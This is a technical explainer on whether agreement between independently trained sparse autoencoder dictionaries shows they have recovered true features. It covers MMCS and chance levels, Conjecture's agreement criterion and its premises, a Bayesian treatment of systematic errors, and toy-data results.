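# Agreement between independently trained sparse dictionaries as a test for true features

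## Sparse dictionaries, true features and how two dictionaries are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to try to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Training produces a dictionary, a list of directions in the space of the larger network's activations. Ideally each direction corresponds to one property of the input, such as the presence of an apostrophe. For a real network, researchers have no list of correct directions to check the dictionary against. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed training several dictionaries and checking how well they agree. Agreement may not show that the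 directions are correct, since several runs could go wrong in the same way. Discussing this question requires a model of the data, a definition of the SAE and a measure of how close two dictionaries are.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with $d$ units produces a vector of $d$ numbers for each input. Suppose the network represents each property of the input, or feature, as a direction in this $d$-dimensional space. At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the layer can keep at most $d$ features entirely separate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d$.

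Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, but sparsity limits the interference. For example, three features can be represented in the plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. If two features are active at strength 1, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are, the vectors cancel. So two dimensions can represent three features as long as the features are rarely active together.

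Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn arrangements of this sort. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at oblique angles, which a purely linear network never did.

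The work on sparse dictionaries turns this picture into an assumption about the data:

$$x = Fs, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad \text{most entries of } s \text{ equal to zero.}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector, the columns $f_1, \dots, f_h$ of the matrix $F$ are the true features, and $s$ holds the strength of each feature on this input. Usually $h$ is larger than $d$. In toy data the experimenter picks $F$ and samples $s$, so learned features can be checked against the true ones. In a language model $F$ is hypothetical. The Conjecture team raised the possibility that a real feature is better described by a spread of directions than by a single one, in which case no $F$ would fit exactly.

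Even in the toy case, $x$ determines the columns of $F$ only up to order and length. Doubling $f_1$ and halving its coefficient leaves every $x$ unchanged, and so does renumbering the features. By convention the columns have length 1, and comparisons should ignore their order.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has one hidden layer of $M$ units. In the version that the Conjecture team used, it computes

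$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dc,$$

and training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The encoder, with weights $W$ and bias $b$, turns $x$ into $M$ non-negative activations $c$. The decoder $D$, whose columns are the dictionary elements, turns these into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, in which the L1 norm is the sum of the activations. If training succeeds, $D$ ends up close to $F$ and $c$ close to $s$, apart from the order of the features, even though $F$ does not appear in the loss.

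The columns of $D$ must have length 1 for the penalty to work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the network could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the dictionary vectors and shrinking the activations to match, without becoming any sparser.

A researcher chooses two main settings, the dictionary size $M$ and the coefficient $\alpha$. A higher $\alpha$ makes fewer units active on each input, and a poor choice leaves too many or too few. Some later designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active units directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero.

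Either way, some units may die, meaning that no input in the training data activates them. Since a dead unit's output is always zero, no gradient reaches its weights, and training cannot revive it without some special intervention. In practice the definition needs a cutoff. The Conjecture team counted a unit as dead if its output was zero throughout a long stretch of recent minibatches. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) sets the cutoff for a language model's neurons at an activation frequency of one in a million. A dead unit's direction remains in the dictionary, roughly where it was when the unit died, and is included in any comparison that does not filter it out.

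### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

The reconstruction term of the loss cannot replace a comparison of dictionaries, because it can be zero for a dictionary chosen without reference to $F$. Let $M = 2d$, and let the dictionary consist of the $d$ coordinate axes and their negatives. Any $x$ then has an exact reconstruction, with its positive coordinates taken from the axes and its negative ones from their negatives. This dictionary needs about $d$ active units per input, so a strong enough sparsity penalty excludes it. A weak penalty may not, and the Conjecture team found autoencoders with low reconstruction loss and poor recovery when $\alpha$ was too small.

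Sparsity alone does not remove the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built toy data from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were far more frequent than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all from the most frequent ones. With all features equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active units across a batch rather than for each input, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a dictionary element with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

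A better fit than the 71% explained variance would not necessarily have improved recovery. *Sparse Transformer* uses a small language model in which one layer's output is, by construction, a sum of 8 vectors chosen from a known set of 8,192. An SAE with matching size and sparsity reached a normalised error of 0.038, but the average cosine between a known vector and the nearest dictionary element was 0.465.

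High explained variance can also hide a poor fit. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined language models in which up to 99.9% of the activation variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately can explain nearly all the variance even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. They report a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

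### Measuring the match

What one wants, then, is a comparison of the directions themselves. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The maximum cosine similarity (MCS) of a direction $a$ against a dictionary $B$ is its cosine with its nearest neighbour there:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(a, B) = \max_{j} \frac{a \cdot b_j}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b_j \rVert}.$$

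The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which the Conjecture team used to score recovery, is the average over a whole set $A$ of $N$ directions:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MCS}(a_i, B).$$

Suppose the three true features are again at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and an SAE has learned elements at 120, 10 and 130 degrees. The cosines are as follows.

| | learned, 120° | learned, 10° | learned, 130° |
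|---|---|---|---|
| true, 0° | −0.50 | 0.98 | −0.64 |
| true, 120° | 1.00 | −0.34 | 0.98 |
| true, 240° | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

The largest entry in each row is the MCS of that true feature: 0.98, 1.00 and −0.34. Their mean, about 0.55, is the MMCS of the true features against the dictionary. MMCS stays the same if the columns are reordered, or if any vector is multiplied by a positive number, since the cosine divides by length. These are the invariances needed for the model $x = Fs$. Reversing a vector's direction can change MMCS, which is appropriate when activations cannot be negative, though some researchers take absolute values of the cosines.

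Read by columns, the table shows that every learned element lies within 10 degrees of some true feature, and the MMCS of the dictionary against the true features is 0.99. This value and the lower one are both correct, but only the lower one reflects the missing feature at 240 degrees. The higher one shows only that the SAE learned nothing far from the true features. MMCS averages over one set, using each element's nearest neighbour in the other, so its value depends on which set comes first. *Group-SAE* (2024) also makes this point before comparing SAEs.

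A measure of recovery should average over the true features, because otherwise a dictionary could score perfectly by containing one true feature many times. When the true features are unavailable, another learned dictionary has to take their place. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes using a larger dictionary as a common choice. The Conjecture team averaged over the smaller dictionary so that surplus elements in the larger one would not lower the score. This also prevents MMCS from detecting duplicates, which the team acknowledged as a weakness.

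One-to-one matching avoids the reuse of neighbours. The Hungarian algorithm takes two dictionaries of equal size $M$ and finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine, and the score is the mean over the pairs:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\left(a_j, b_{\pi(j)}\right).$$

In the example, the learned elements at 120 and 130 degrees can no longer both be matched to the true feature at 120. One of them has to be paired with the feature at 240, and the score is 0.55 in either direction. A one-to-one score can never exceed the corresponding MMCS, because no partner can be more similar to an element than its nearest neighbour. In practice the gap is often small. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, computed both scores for SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M and found that MMCS was slightly higher, with very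 similar trends as they varied the settings. The elements that scored better under MMCS were those whose nearest neighbour was already paired with another element. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a Hungarian pairing and an MMCS averaged over the two directions. Averaging removes the asymmetry but still allows several elements to be matched to the same neighbour.

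### The chance level

An MMCS of 0.3 may not be even weak evidence of a match, because a given feature is never very far from the nearest of several thousand random directions.

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are close to perpendicular when $d$ is large (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013, *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*). Their cosine has a roughly Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. MCS, however, is the largest of $M$ such cosines. This maximum is below a value $t$ only if all $M$ cosines are, so its cumulative distribution is that of a single cosine raised to the power $M$ (Huben, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*).

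A formula for the average follows from a standard bound. The expected maximum of $M$ Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, as set out by Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. Putting $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$ gives

$$\text{chance level} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}}.$$

Huben's comparisons used a layer with $d = 128$ and a largest dictionary of $M = 8192$. For these values, $2 \ln M = 18.02$, and the formula gives $\sqrt{18.02/128} = 0.375$.

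This is an upper bound under the Gaussian approximation, and it overshoots. Extreme-value theory supplies a correction. In the version stated by Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, the maximum of $M$ standard Gaussians centres on

$$\sqrt{2 \ln M} - \frac{\ln \ln M + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2 \ln M}},$$

which here is $4.245 - 0.557 = 3.688$. The distribution around this centre leans to the right, and its mean lies higher by $0.577/\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, or 0.136. The sum is 3.824, and dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ gives 0.34. (The exact distribution of cosines on the sphere has slightly thinner tails than the Gaussian, which takes off about another hundredth.)

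The chance level rises slowly with dictionary size, from about 0.25 for 256 elements to 0.34 for 8,192 at $d = 128$. It falls much faster as the dimension increases, to about 0.12 for 8,192 elements at $d = 1024$. The same MMCS can therefore mean different things in two experiments. In *Sparse Transformer*, with 256 dimensions and 8,192 elements, chance is about 0.24, so the SAE's 0.465 was above chance but still very far from recovery.

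In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu corrects for chance by reporting MMCS as a multiple of its chance level. For a small transformer with $d = 128$, MMCS between runs settled at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. Liu's predicted chance levels were within 0.03% of simulated ones for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

All of this assumes that random directions spread evenly over the whole space. Real activations often do not, so dictionary elements may concentrate where the data lie. If two unrelated dictionaries each had 8,192 random elements in the same 32-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional space, they would score about 0.6 against each other.

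## The agreement criterion and the argument behind it

On toy data, one can choose the settings of an SAE by training a dictionary for every combination of size $M$ and sparsity coefficient $\alpha$, computing the MMCS of the true features $F$ against each dictionary, and keeping the dictionary with the highest MMCS. On a language model nobody can compute this MMCS, because nobody knows $F$ or even how many columns it has. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also found that a larger dictionary needed a larger $\alpha$, so they had to search over both settings together.

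They proposed three signals that a researcher can compute without $F$. They hoped that if some property of real activations made one signal unreliable, the others would still indicate the right settings. One signal is the appearance of dead units, which almost never occurred in the toy data when the dictionary was no larger than the set of true features. Another is a flat region in the loss. Each of the two loss terms barely changes over some range of $\alpha$, and recovery was high where these ranges overlapped. The third is agreement between dictionaries.

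Sharkey, Braun and Millidge soon dropped the loss signal. In *Minor sparse coding update*, their slides on work from early 2023, they marked it "deprecated" and kept the other two signals. According to a comment on the accompanying post, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, full and partial recovery were hardest to tell apart by this method.

### Comparing each dictionary with the larger ones

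Suppose a researcher has trained dictionaries of sizes $M_1 < M_2 < \dots < M_n$ at each of several values of $\alpha$. Write $D_i(\alpha)$ for the dictionary of size $M_i$. Its agreement score is its average MMCS against all the larger dictionaries:

$$A_i(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n-i} \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \mathrm{MMCS}\big(D_i(\alpha),\, D_j(\alpha)\big).$$

The agreement criterion selects the size and coefficient at which this score peaks. It needs no training beyond the grid search, because each dictionary is scored against the larger ones in the grid. The largest dictionary gets no score, so the search has to extend beyond the size one hopes to find.

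"The same $\alpha$" meant a different effective penalty for each dictionary size. The Conjecture team later explained that their code penalized the mean of the hidden activations, whereas the formula for the loss uses their sum. The effective coefficient in the formula was therefore $\alpha/M$, which differed by a factor of eight between dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 elements with the same nominal $\alpha$. A replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, traced the apparent need for a larger $\alpha$ in larger dictionaries to this division. With the division removed, one coefficient suited a broad range of sizes.

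### The four cases

To justify the rule, the team asked what the MMCS should be between two dictionaries that start from different initialisations, with $\alpha$ at a good value. As before, $h$ is the number of true features.

| Sizes | What the dictionaries should contain | Predicted MMCS |
|---|---|---|
| Both equal to $h$ | The true features, in different orders | High |
| One smaller than $h$, one equal to $h$ | The smaller has only some true features, or combinations of them | Lower |
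| One equal to $h$, one larger than $h$ | Both have all the true features, and the larger has surplus elements | High |
| Both larger than $h$ | Both have all the true features and surplus elements of their own | Lower |

The score stays high when only the larger dictionary has surplus elements, because the average runs over the smaller one. If both have surplus elements, those of the smaller dictionary enter the average and pull it down. The size of the drop is easy to estimate. Suppose both dictionaries contain every true feature exactly, and the surplus elements of the smaller one, of size $M_1$, point in random directions. Each true feature then contributes 1 and each surplus element contributes the chance level, here $\gamma$, so that

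$$\mathrm{MMCS} \approx \frac{h + (M_1 - h)\,\gamma}{M_1}.$$

The team's first toy data has 512 true features in 256 dimensions. A dictionary of 512 elements would score 1 against any larger one. A dictionary of 1,024 elements would score 0.61 against one of 2,048, where the chance level is about 0.22, and a dictionary of 2,048 would score 0.42 against one of 4,096. So the score should drop clearly once the smaller dictionary has more elements than there are true features.

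This depends on what the surplus elements are. Dead units may well point in nearly random directions, but a surplus element could also duplicate a true feature, and then it would have a nearly perfect match in the other dictionary. If all surplus elements were duplicates, the score would stay near 1 at every size above $h$, and the criterion would give no upper limit on dictionary size.

A similar difficulty arises when a dictionary is too small. It can merge features that often occur together, for instance by learning the direction halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$. If these two are perpendicular, the merged element has a cosine of only 0.71 with either, which lowers agreement with a dictionary of the right size. Or it can learn the most frequent features exactly and leave out the rest. Every element then has a perfect match in the larger dictionary, and the MMCS is near 1 although most of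 the true features may be missing. The MMCS would therefore rise as dictionary size approaches $h$ only to the extent that small dictionaries merge features, which has to be determined by experiment.

If the sparsity coefficient $\alpha$ is too high, many units die, and their largely arbitrary directions lower the score. If it is too low, the loss hardly distinguishes the true dictionary from many others that reconstruct the data equally well, so two runs are unlikely to find the same one.

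A peak alone does not show that the data has sparse features, because any finite grid of settings has a highest score and the rule will return it either way. A reader of the team's report suggested testing the method on data without sparse features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters or random points in a square, to see whether it produced strong false positives. A team member replied that they would also be curious to see the results.

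### Settings, training time and single elements

The agreement criterion was originally a way to choose settings, and in particular to know when to stop enlarging the dictionary, since larger dictionaries take more compute to train. Researchers soon drew other conclusions from the same numbers, and those conclusions need different assumptions.

For choosing settings, only the location of the peak in agreement matters. Suppose one element in ten is false at every setting and recurs in every run. These elements would inflate scores roughly equally at every setting, so the peak could still fall at the settings with the best recovery. It would move only if false elements recurred more at some settings than at others. However, the peak is little evidence that any particular element is true. A dictionary trained at the best available settings might still contain many false directions.

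Agreement can also help decide when to stop training, because the loss can level off while the directions are still moving. When agreement on a language model came out low, the Conjecture team suggested that longer training might help even though the loss had approximately converged. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* examines whether its dictionaries were undertrained. With more training, MMCS against larger dictionaries rose slowly, while the number of elements with an MCS above 0.9 grew significantly. To use agreement this way, one keeps the settings fixed and tracks the score during training. If the score is still rising, the runs have not settled. Once it stops rising, they may have settled, but possibly on a false dictionary. Two runs can also each stop changing without agreeing, in which case more training will not help.

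The most ambitious use of agreement is to accept or reject individual elements. Logan Riggs, in *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, compared two separately trained dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-70M and treated an element with a close match in the other dictionary as a "real" feature. One such element, with an MCS of about 0.99, responded to the dollar signs that mark mathematics in LaTeX. Its activation dropped sharply when Riggs added the word "sold" to the context, so that the sign suggested money. This test is independent of the agreement and supports the interpretation of this one element. Huben, in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, suggested more speculatively that recurring elements in general are the real features and that the others are dead units or noise.

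When agreement is used to accept individual elements, the absolute level of agreement matters, and so does the chance that a false element would reach the same level. If a tenth of all elements are errors that recur across dictionaries, the choice of settings may still be sound, but the list of accepted elements will include all of those errors.

### The premises

The Conjecture team justified the method by saying that a dictionary can go wrong in many ways, but there is "only one way to be right". Riggs used nearly the same words about single dictionary elements. The argument has three premises.

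1. One true dictionary exists, up to the order and length of its columns.
2. At the right settings, every run finds it.
3. Wrong dictionaries differ from run to run.

If all three premises hold, dictionaries agree exactly when they are correct, so the settings with the best agreement are those at which the true features have appeared. The premises that one true dictionary exists and that every run finds it imply that correct runs agree. But the criterion is used to infer correctness from agreement, which requires that wrong runs disagree.

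Toy data is generated from one true dictionary. The premise can still fail in the relevant sense if another dictionary accounts for the data equally well, because no training method could then determine which of the two generated the data. For a language model, even the existence of $F$ is a hypothesis.

The argument depends on training finding the true dictionary in every run. The Conjecture team had thought that an autoencoder might well reach a low reconstruction loss without recovering the features, and they reported "slight surprise" that recovery worked in their toy data. If this premise fails, any correct dictionaries may still agree with each other, but disagreement no longer shows that a given run is wrong.

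Wrong dictionaries may still agree, because training runs do not necessarily choose among the many wrong answers at random. Two pupils who both forget to carry in a long multiplication will write down the same wrong number. Runs of an SAE minimise the same loss with the same architecture and training procedure, usually on the same data. The random seed changes the starting point and often the order of the data. If a false dictionary minimises the loss, better training will bring the runs closer to it and to each other.

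A reader of the Conjecture report gave a small example of how runs can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose an SAE with a single feature has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess. For a positive guess $g$ the loss is $(2-g)^2 + g$, which is smallest at $g = 1.5$. Every run that trains successfully will therefore return 1.5, which is 25% too low. This example concerns the strength of a feature, which the penalty could in principle reduce while leaving the direction correct. Training can also favor wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses toy data to show that, when the number of active units is too low, an SAE that mixes correlated features reconstructs the data better than one with the correct features. Since all runs are trained to reduce error, they may well learn the same mixtures.

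Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can expose some errors that two dictionaries of the same size could share. If an element merges two features only because the dictionary has no room for both, another dictionary of that size could contain the same merged element. A larger dictionary can separate the two features, which leaves the merged element without a match. But an error that reduces the loss at every size compared will pass both tests.

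### What a match is worth

How much such errors matter can be put in numbers for a single element. Take an element from one run, and call it "found" in another run if that run's dictionary contains a direction close enough to it, with a cosine above 0.9, say. Let

- $p$ be the chance, before any comparison, that the element is true;
- $b$ be the chance that a false element is a systematic error, one that recurs in every run because of shared bias;
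- $r$ be the chance that any other false element recurs in a given further run.

Assume for now that true features recur in every run, and that the accidental recurrences counted by $r$ are independent of each other. After $k$ runs, including the one that supplied the element, a true feature is certain to have survived and so is a systematic error. Any other false element has survived $k-1$ comparisons, with probability $r^{k-1}$. Bayes' rule then gives

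$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{found in all } k \text{ runs}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\left(b + (1-b)\,r^{k-1}\right)}.$$

This example assumes that half of the elements are true, $p = 0.5$, and that an ordinary false element recurs one time in a hundred, $r = 0.01$. This value of $r$ allows generously for coincidence. In 128 dimensions, the chance that any of 8,192 random directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with another randomly drawn direction is below $10^{-40}$. A much higher $r$ is plausible only because false elements are not random directions and may cluster where the data lie. These assumptions give the following probabilities.

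| Share of false elements that are systematic, $b$ | Two runs | Three runs | Limit for many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 0.2 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Without systematic errors, a single match raises the probability that an element is true from 0.5 to 0.99, and a third run makes it nearly certain. If one false element in five is systematic, two runs give only 0.83, and a thousand runs would still give 0.83. The second run removes almost all the accidental errors, and further runs cannot detect the systematic ones that remain.

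The limit is easier to see in odds, the ratio of the probability that the element is true to the probability that it is false. Agreement multiplies the prior odds by

$$\frac{1}{b + (1-b)\,r^{k-1}},$$

which can never exceed $1/b$. With $b = 0.2$, then, no number of matching runs can improve the odds by more than a factor of five. This is enough if most elements were likely to be true in the first place. If only one in ten was, the probability rises from 0.10 to at most 0.36, and an element found in every run is still more likely to be false than true.

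The conclusion to draw from agreement therefore depends mainly on $b$. We cannot estimate $b$ from the runs, because a systematic error and a true feature both turn up every time, so the formula treats them identically. Taking a match as near proof in effect assumes that $b$ is close to zero, which restates for single elements the premise that wrong dictionaries differ.

The Conjecture team suggested improving their language-model results by training several dictionaries and averaging the most similar features, but the same limit applies to this method. The later slides by Sharkey and colleagues still list combining similar features from different autoencoders as a next step. If each learned direction is the true direction plus a displacement shared across runs plus noise specific to the run, averaging over $k$ runs shrinks the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ but leaves the displacement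 unchanged.

### If true features do not always recur

The calculation assumes that each true feature turns up in every run, which is the premise that every run finds the true dictionary, applied to individual elements. This assumption could fail because a dictionary with fewer elements than there are true features has to miss some of them. Rare features may also give too weak a training signal for every run to learn them, and a unit that would have learned one may die early.

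Riggs's comparison gives some evidence of this. The post reports more than 600 features, though Riggs expected 8,000 to 16,000 to be learnable in that layer. Most of the elements with low MCS were dead, and among the rest, those with lower MCS tended to respond to several unrelated things, but a few looked like clear features. After training other dictionaries on more data, Riggs added that more of the low-MCS elements seemed meaningful, so one dictionary had found features that another had missed. Riggs judged this by looking at examples, which does not establish that an element is a true feature. Still, it counts against rejecting an element just because a second run lacks it.

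Let $q$ be the chance that a true feature recurs in a given further run, independently of the others. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{found in all } k \text{ runs}) = \frac{p\,q^{k-1}}{p\,q^{k-1} + (1-p)\left(b + (1-b)\,r^{k-1}\right)}.$$

If there are no systematic errors, an imperfect $q$ has little effect on how reliable the passing elements are. With $q = 0.7$ and the other values as before, two runs still give 0.99. But coverage drops, and after three runs only 49% of the true features in the original dictionary are still on the list.

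Systematic errors make this much worse. With $q = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, the probability that an element found in every run is true is 0.77 for two runs, 0.71 for three, 0.55 for five and 0.17 for ten. Each added run removes some true features but none of the systematic errors, so requiring agreement across more runs leaves a list with a larger share of errors. This probability would fall less steeply if $q$ varied between features. Frequent features might recur in nearly every run and rare ones in hardly any, so the true features left after many runs would be mostly the frequent ones.

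A missing match also becomes weaker evidence that an element is false. If true features always recur, an element missing from the second run is certainly false. With $q = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, such an element still has a 27% chance of being true.

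## The toy-data tests of 2022 and 2023

On toy data, experimenters can compute both agreement and recovery at every setting, so they can check whether the settings with the best agreement are the ones that recover the true features. The Conjecture team did this in its December 2022 report and repeated the test on harder data in early 2023. Two other researchers replicated the original test in June 2023.

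### The data

The team drew 512 directions at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions to serve as the true features. To make each activation vector, it picked an average of five features, scaled each by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and added them together. Robert Huben, who wrote an explanation of the report, says the dataset had about 15 million vectors. At that size, an average feature was active in roughly 150,000 of them.

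To make the data more like neural activity, the team made feature frequencies fall off exponentially and correlated the features' activation probabilities with one another. The team added no noise, so the model $x = Fs$ held exactly.

The team trained every dictionary with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Each started from an orthogonal initialisation, which spreads the starting directions more evenly than independent random draws would. The team varied the sparsity coefficient $\alpha$ and the dictionary size $M$.

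### Recovery

With $M$ fixed at the correct value of 512, recovery was high for $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 0.3 and fell on either side. To see how strong a penalty this is, one has to recall that the team divided the sum of the activations by $M$. It also divided the squared error by the 256 dimensions. Multiplying the whole loss by 256 leaves the squared error at full size and gives the sum of the activations a weight of

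$$\beta = \frac{256\,\alpha}{M}.$$

At $M = 512$, the good range of $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$ between 0.015 and 0.15. A penalty of weight $\beta$ lowers the best estimate of a single active feature's strength by $\beta/2$, here between 0.0075 and 0.075. The strengths average 0.5, so the penalty biased the estimates by up to about 15%, but the SAE still found the right directions.

The team then varied the dictionary size. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many elements as there were true features recovered nearly all of them, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the size grew. This was encouraging for work on language models, where the number of features is unknown, because a researcher could choose a dictionary that was much too large with little downside except the extra compute.

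In an appendix, the team also trained a denoising autoencoder, which receives an input with noise added and learns to reconstruct the clean version. They used simpler data, in which all features were equally frequent and uncorrelated. With the right amount of noise, the autoencoder also recovered the true features, usually with a very slightly lower MMCS, though the acceptable range of noise was narrower than the acceptable range of $\alpha$. This suggests that more than one training method can recover true features, at least on easy data.

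### Where agreement was highest

The team plotted heat maps over $\alpha$ and $M$ of both recovery and each dictionary's agreement with the larger ones. It reported that agreement peaked at the correct size and the best penalty, as predicted, and concluded that one could "perhaps" use agreement to search for good settings.

Huben disagreed with this reading of the team's map. He saw very high agreement over a range of settings, including some where the dictionary had fewer elements than there were true features. The highest agreement appeared to be at $\alpha = 0.18$ with 256 elements, half the number of true features. He conjectured that a small dictionary learns the true features one by one in descending order of frequency, and so contains a subset of what a larger dictionary contains, rather than merging features as the team's argument had allowed.

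The two sides were reading colours off a heat map, on which small differences are hard to judge. But Huben's conjecture has a consequence that one can calculate. Suppose a dictionary contains exactly the 256 commonest of the 512 true features, and a larger dictionary contains all 512. Every element of the smaller one has a perfect match in the larger one, so their MMCS is 1. Recovery averages over the true features. The 256 that the dictionary contains contribute 1 each, and the other 256 contribute the chance level, which for 256 random directions in 256 dimensions is about 0.18. So

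$$\text{recovery} = \frac{256 \times 1 + 256 \times 0.18}{512} \approx 0.59.$$

The agreement score is perfect, and half of the features are missing.

The same calculation works for other dictionary sizes. In the table below, dictionaries with fewer than 512 elements contain exact copies of the most common features, and those with more than 512 contain all the features plus extra elements in random directions. Each is compared with a dictionary twice its size.

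| Dictionary size | Agreement | Elements with a close match | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 128 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 256 | 0.59 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 512 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 512 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.42 | 512 | 1.00 |

Agreement is flat up to the correct dictionary size, 512, and then drops, while recovery rises up to 512 and is flat from there. The correct size is therefore the largest one at which agreement is still high. Choosing the size with the highest agreement would not distinguish it from smaller sizes.

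In practice small inaccuracies will break the tie, and they probably favour dictionaries that are too small. An SAE trains on more examples of common features and may learn them more accurately. Suppose every run learns the more common half of the features with a cosine of 0.99 to the true direction and the rest with 0.95. If the errors of two runs are unrelated, the cosine between their versions of a feature is the product of each version's cosine to the true direction, which is 0.98 for a common feature and 0.90 for a rare one. A dictionary of 256 elements, which holds only the common half, then has an agreement score of 0.98, and one of 512 elements, which holds both halves, has 0.94. The agreement criterion would select the smaller dictionary, although its recovery is about 0.59 and the larger one's is 0.97. This would produce the pattern Huben saw.

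### Why a small dictionary might leave features out

How often features occur together determines whether small dictionaries omit them or merge them. A case with two features and a single unit shows this. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular, with probabilities $p_1 > p_2$ of being active, and let $q$ be the probability that both are active. Their strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the team's data. The unit has one direction $u$, at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$.

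Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best $u$ is the one with the highest average of $(u \cdot x)^2$, since this is the part of the squared length of $x$ that the unit can reconstruct. The average square of a uniform strength is 1/3, and the average product of two independent ones is 1/4, so the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{p_1}{3}\cos^2\theta + \frac{p_2}{3}\sin^2\theta + \frac{q}{2}\sin\theta\cos\theta.$$

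Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{3q}{2(p_1 - p_2)}.$$

When $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, independent features give $q = 0.0002$ and a best angle of less than one degree. The unit learns the more common feature almost exactly and does not learn the other. If the rarer feature occurs only with the more common one, then $q = 0.01$ and the best angle is about 28 degrees. The unit then matches neither feature exactly, with a cosine of 0.88 to the more common one and 0.47 to the rarer one.

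So Huben's conjecture is what one would expect for features that are nearly independent and differ in frequency. A member of the Conjecture team, answering a question about the later slides, also strongly suspected that an SAE learns the most frequent features first. This is consistent with the study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which the few true features that most of their SAE designs recovered were nearly all among the most frequent.

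A small dictionary can also leave out rare features and still reconstruct most of the data. If a feature's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, the 256 most common of 512 features account for 90% of all activations.

### What agreement with larger dictionaries can detect

Agreement with a larger dictionary measures, at best, precision, the share of the smaller dictionary's elements that are true features. It does not measure recall, the share of true features that the smaller dictionary contains. The comparison can expose a false element that the larger dictionary does not share, but it cannot detect a missing feature because the smaller dictionary has no element to compare.

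Averaging over the larger dictionary instead would lower the score both when the smaller dictionary lacks features and when the larger one has added useless elements, with no way to tell the two apart from the score. In the idealised case, a dictionary of 256 elements would get 0.59 against one of 512, while a correct dictionary of 512 would get 0.60 against one of 1,024, because half of the larger dictionary is surplus.

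Counting matches works better. The count, in the third column of the table, grows with dictionary size until it reaches 512 and then stops, so the value at which it levels off gives the number of features. This still assumes that a large enough dictionary learns every feature. If dictionaries of every size miss the rarest features, the count levels off too low.

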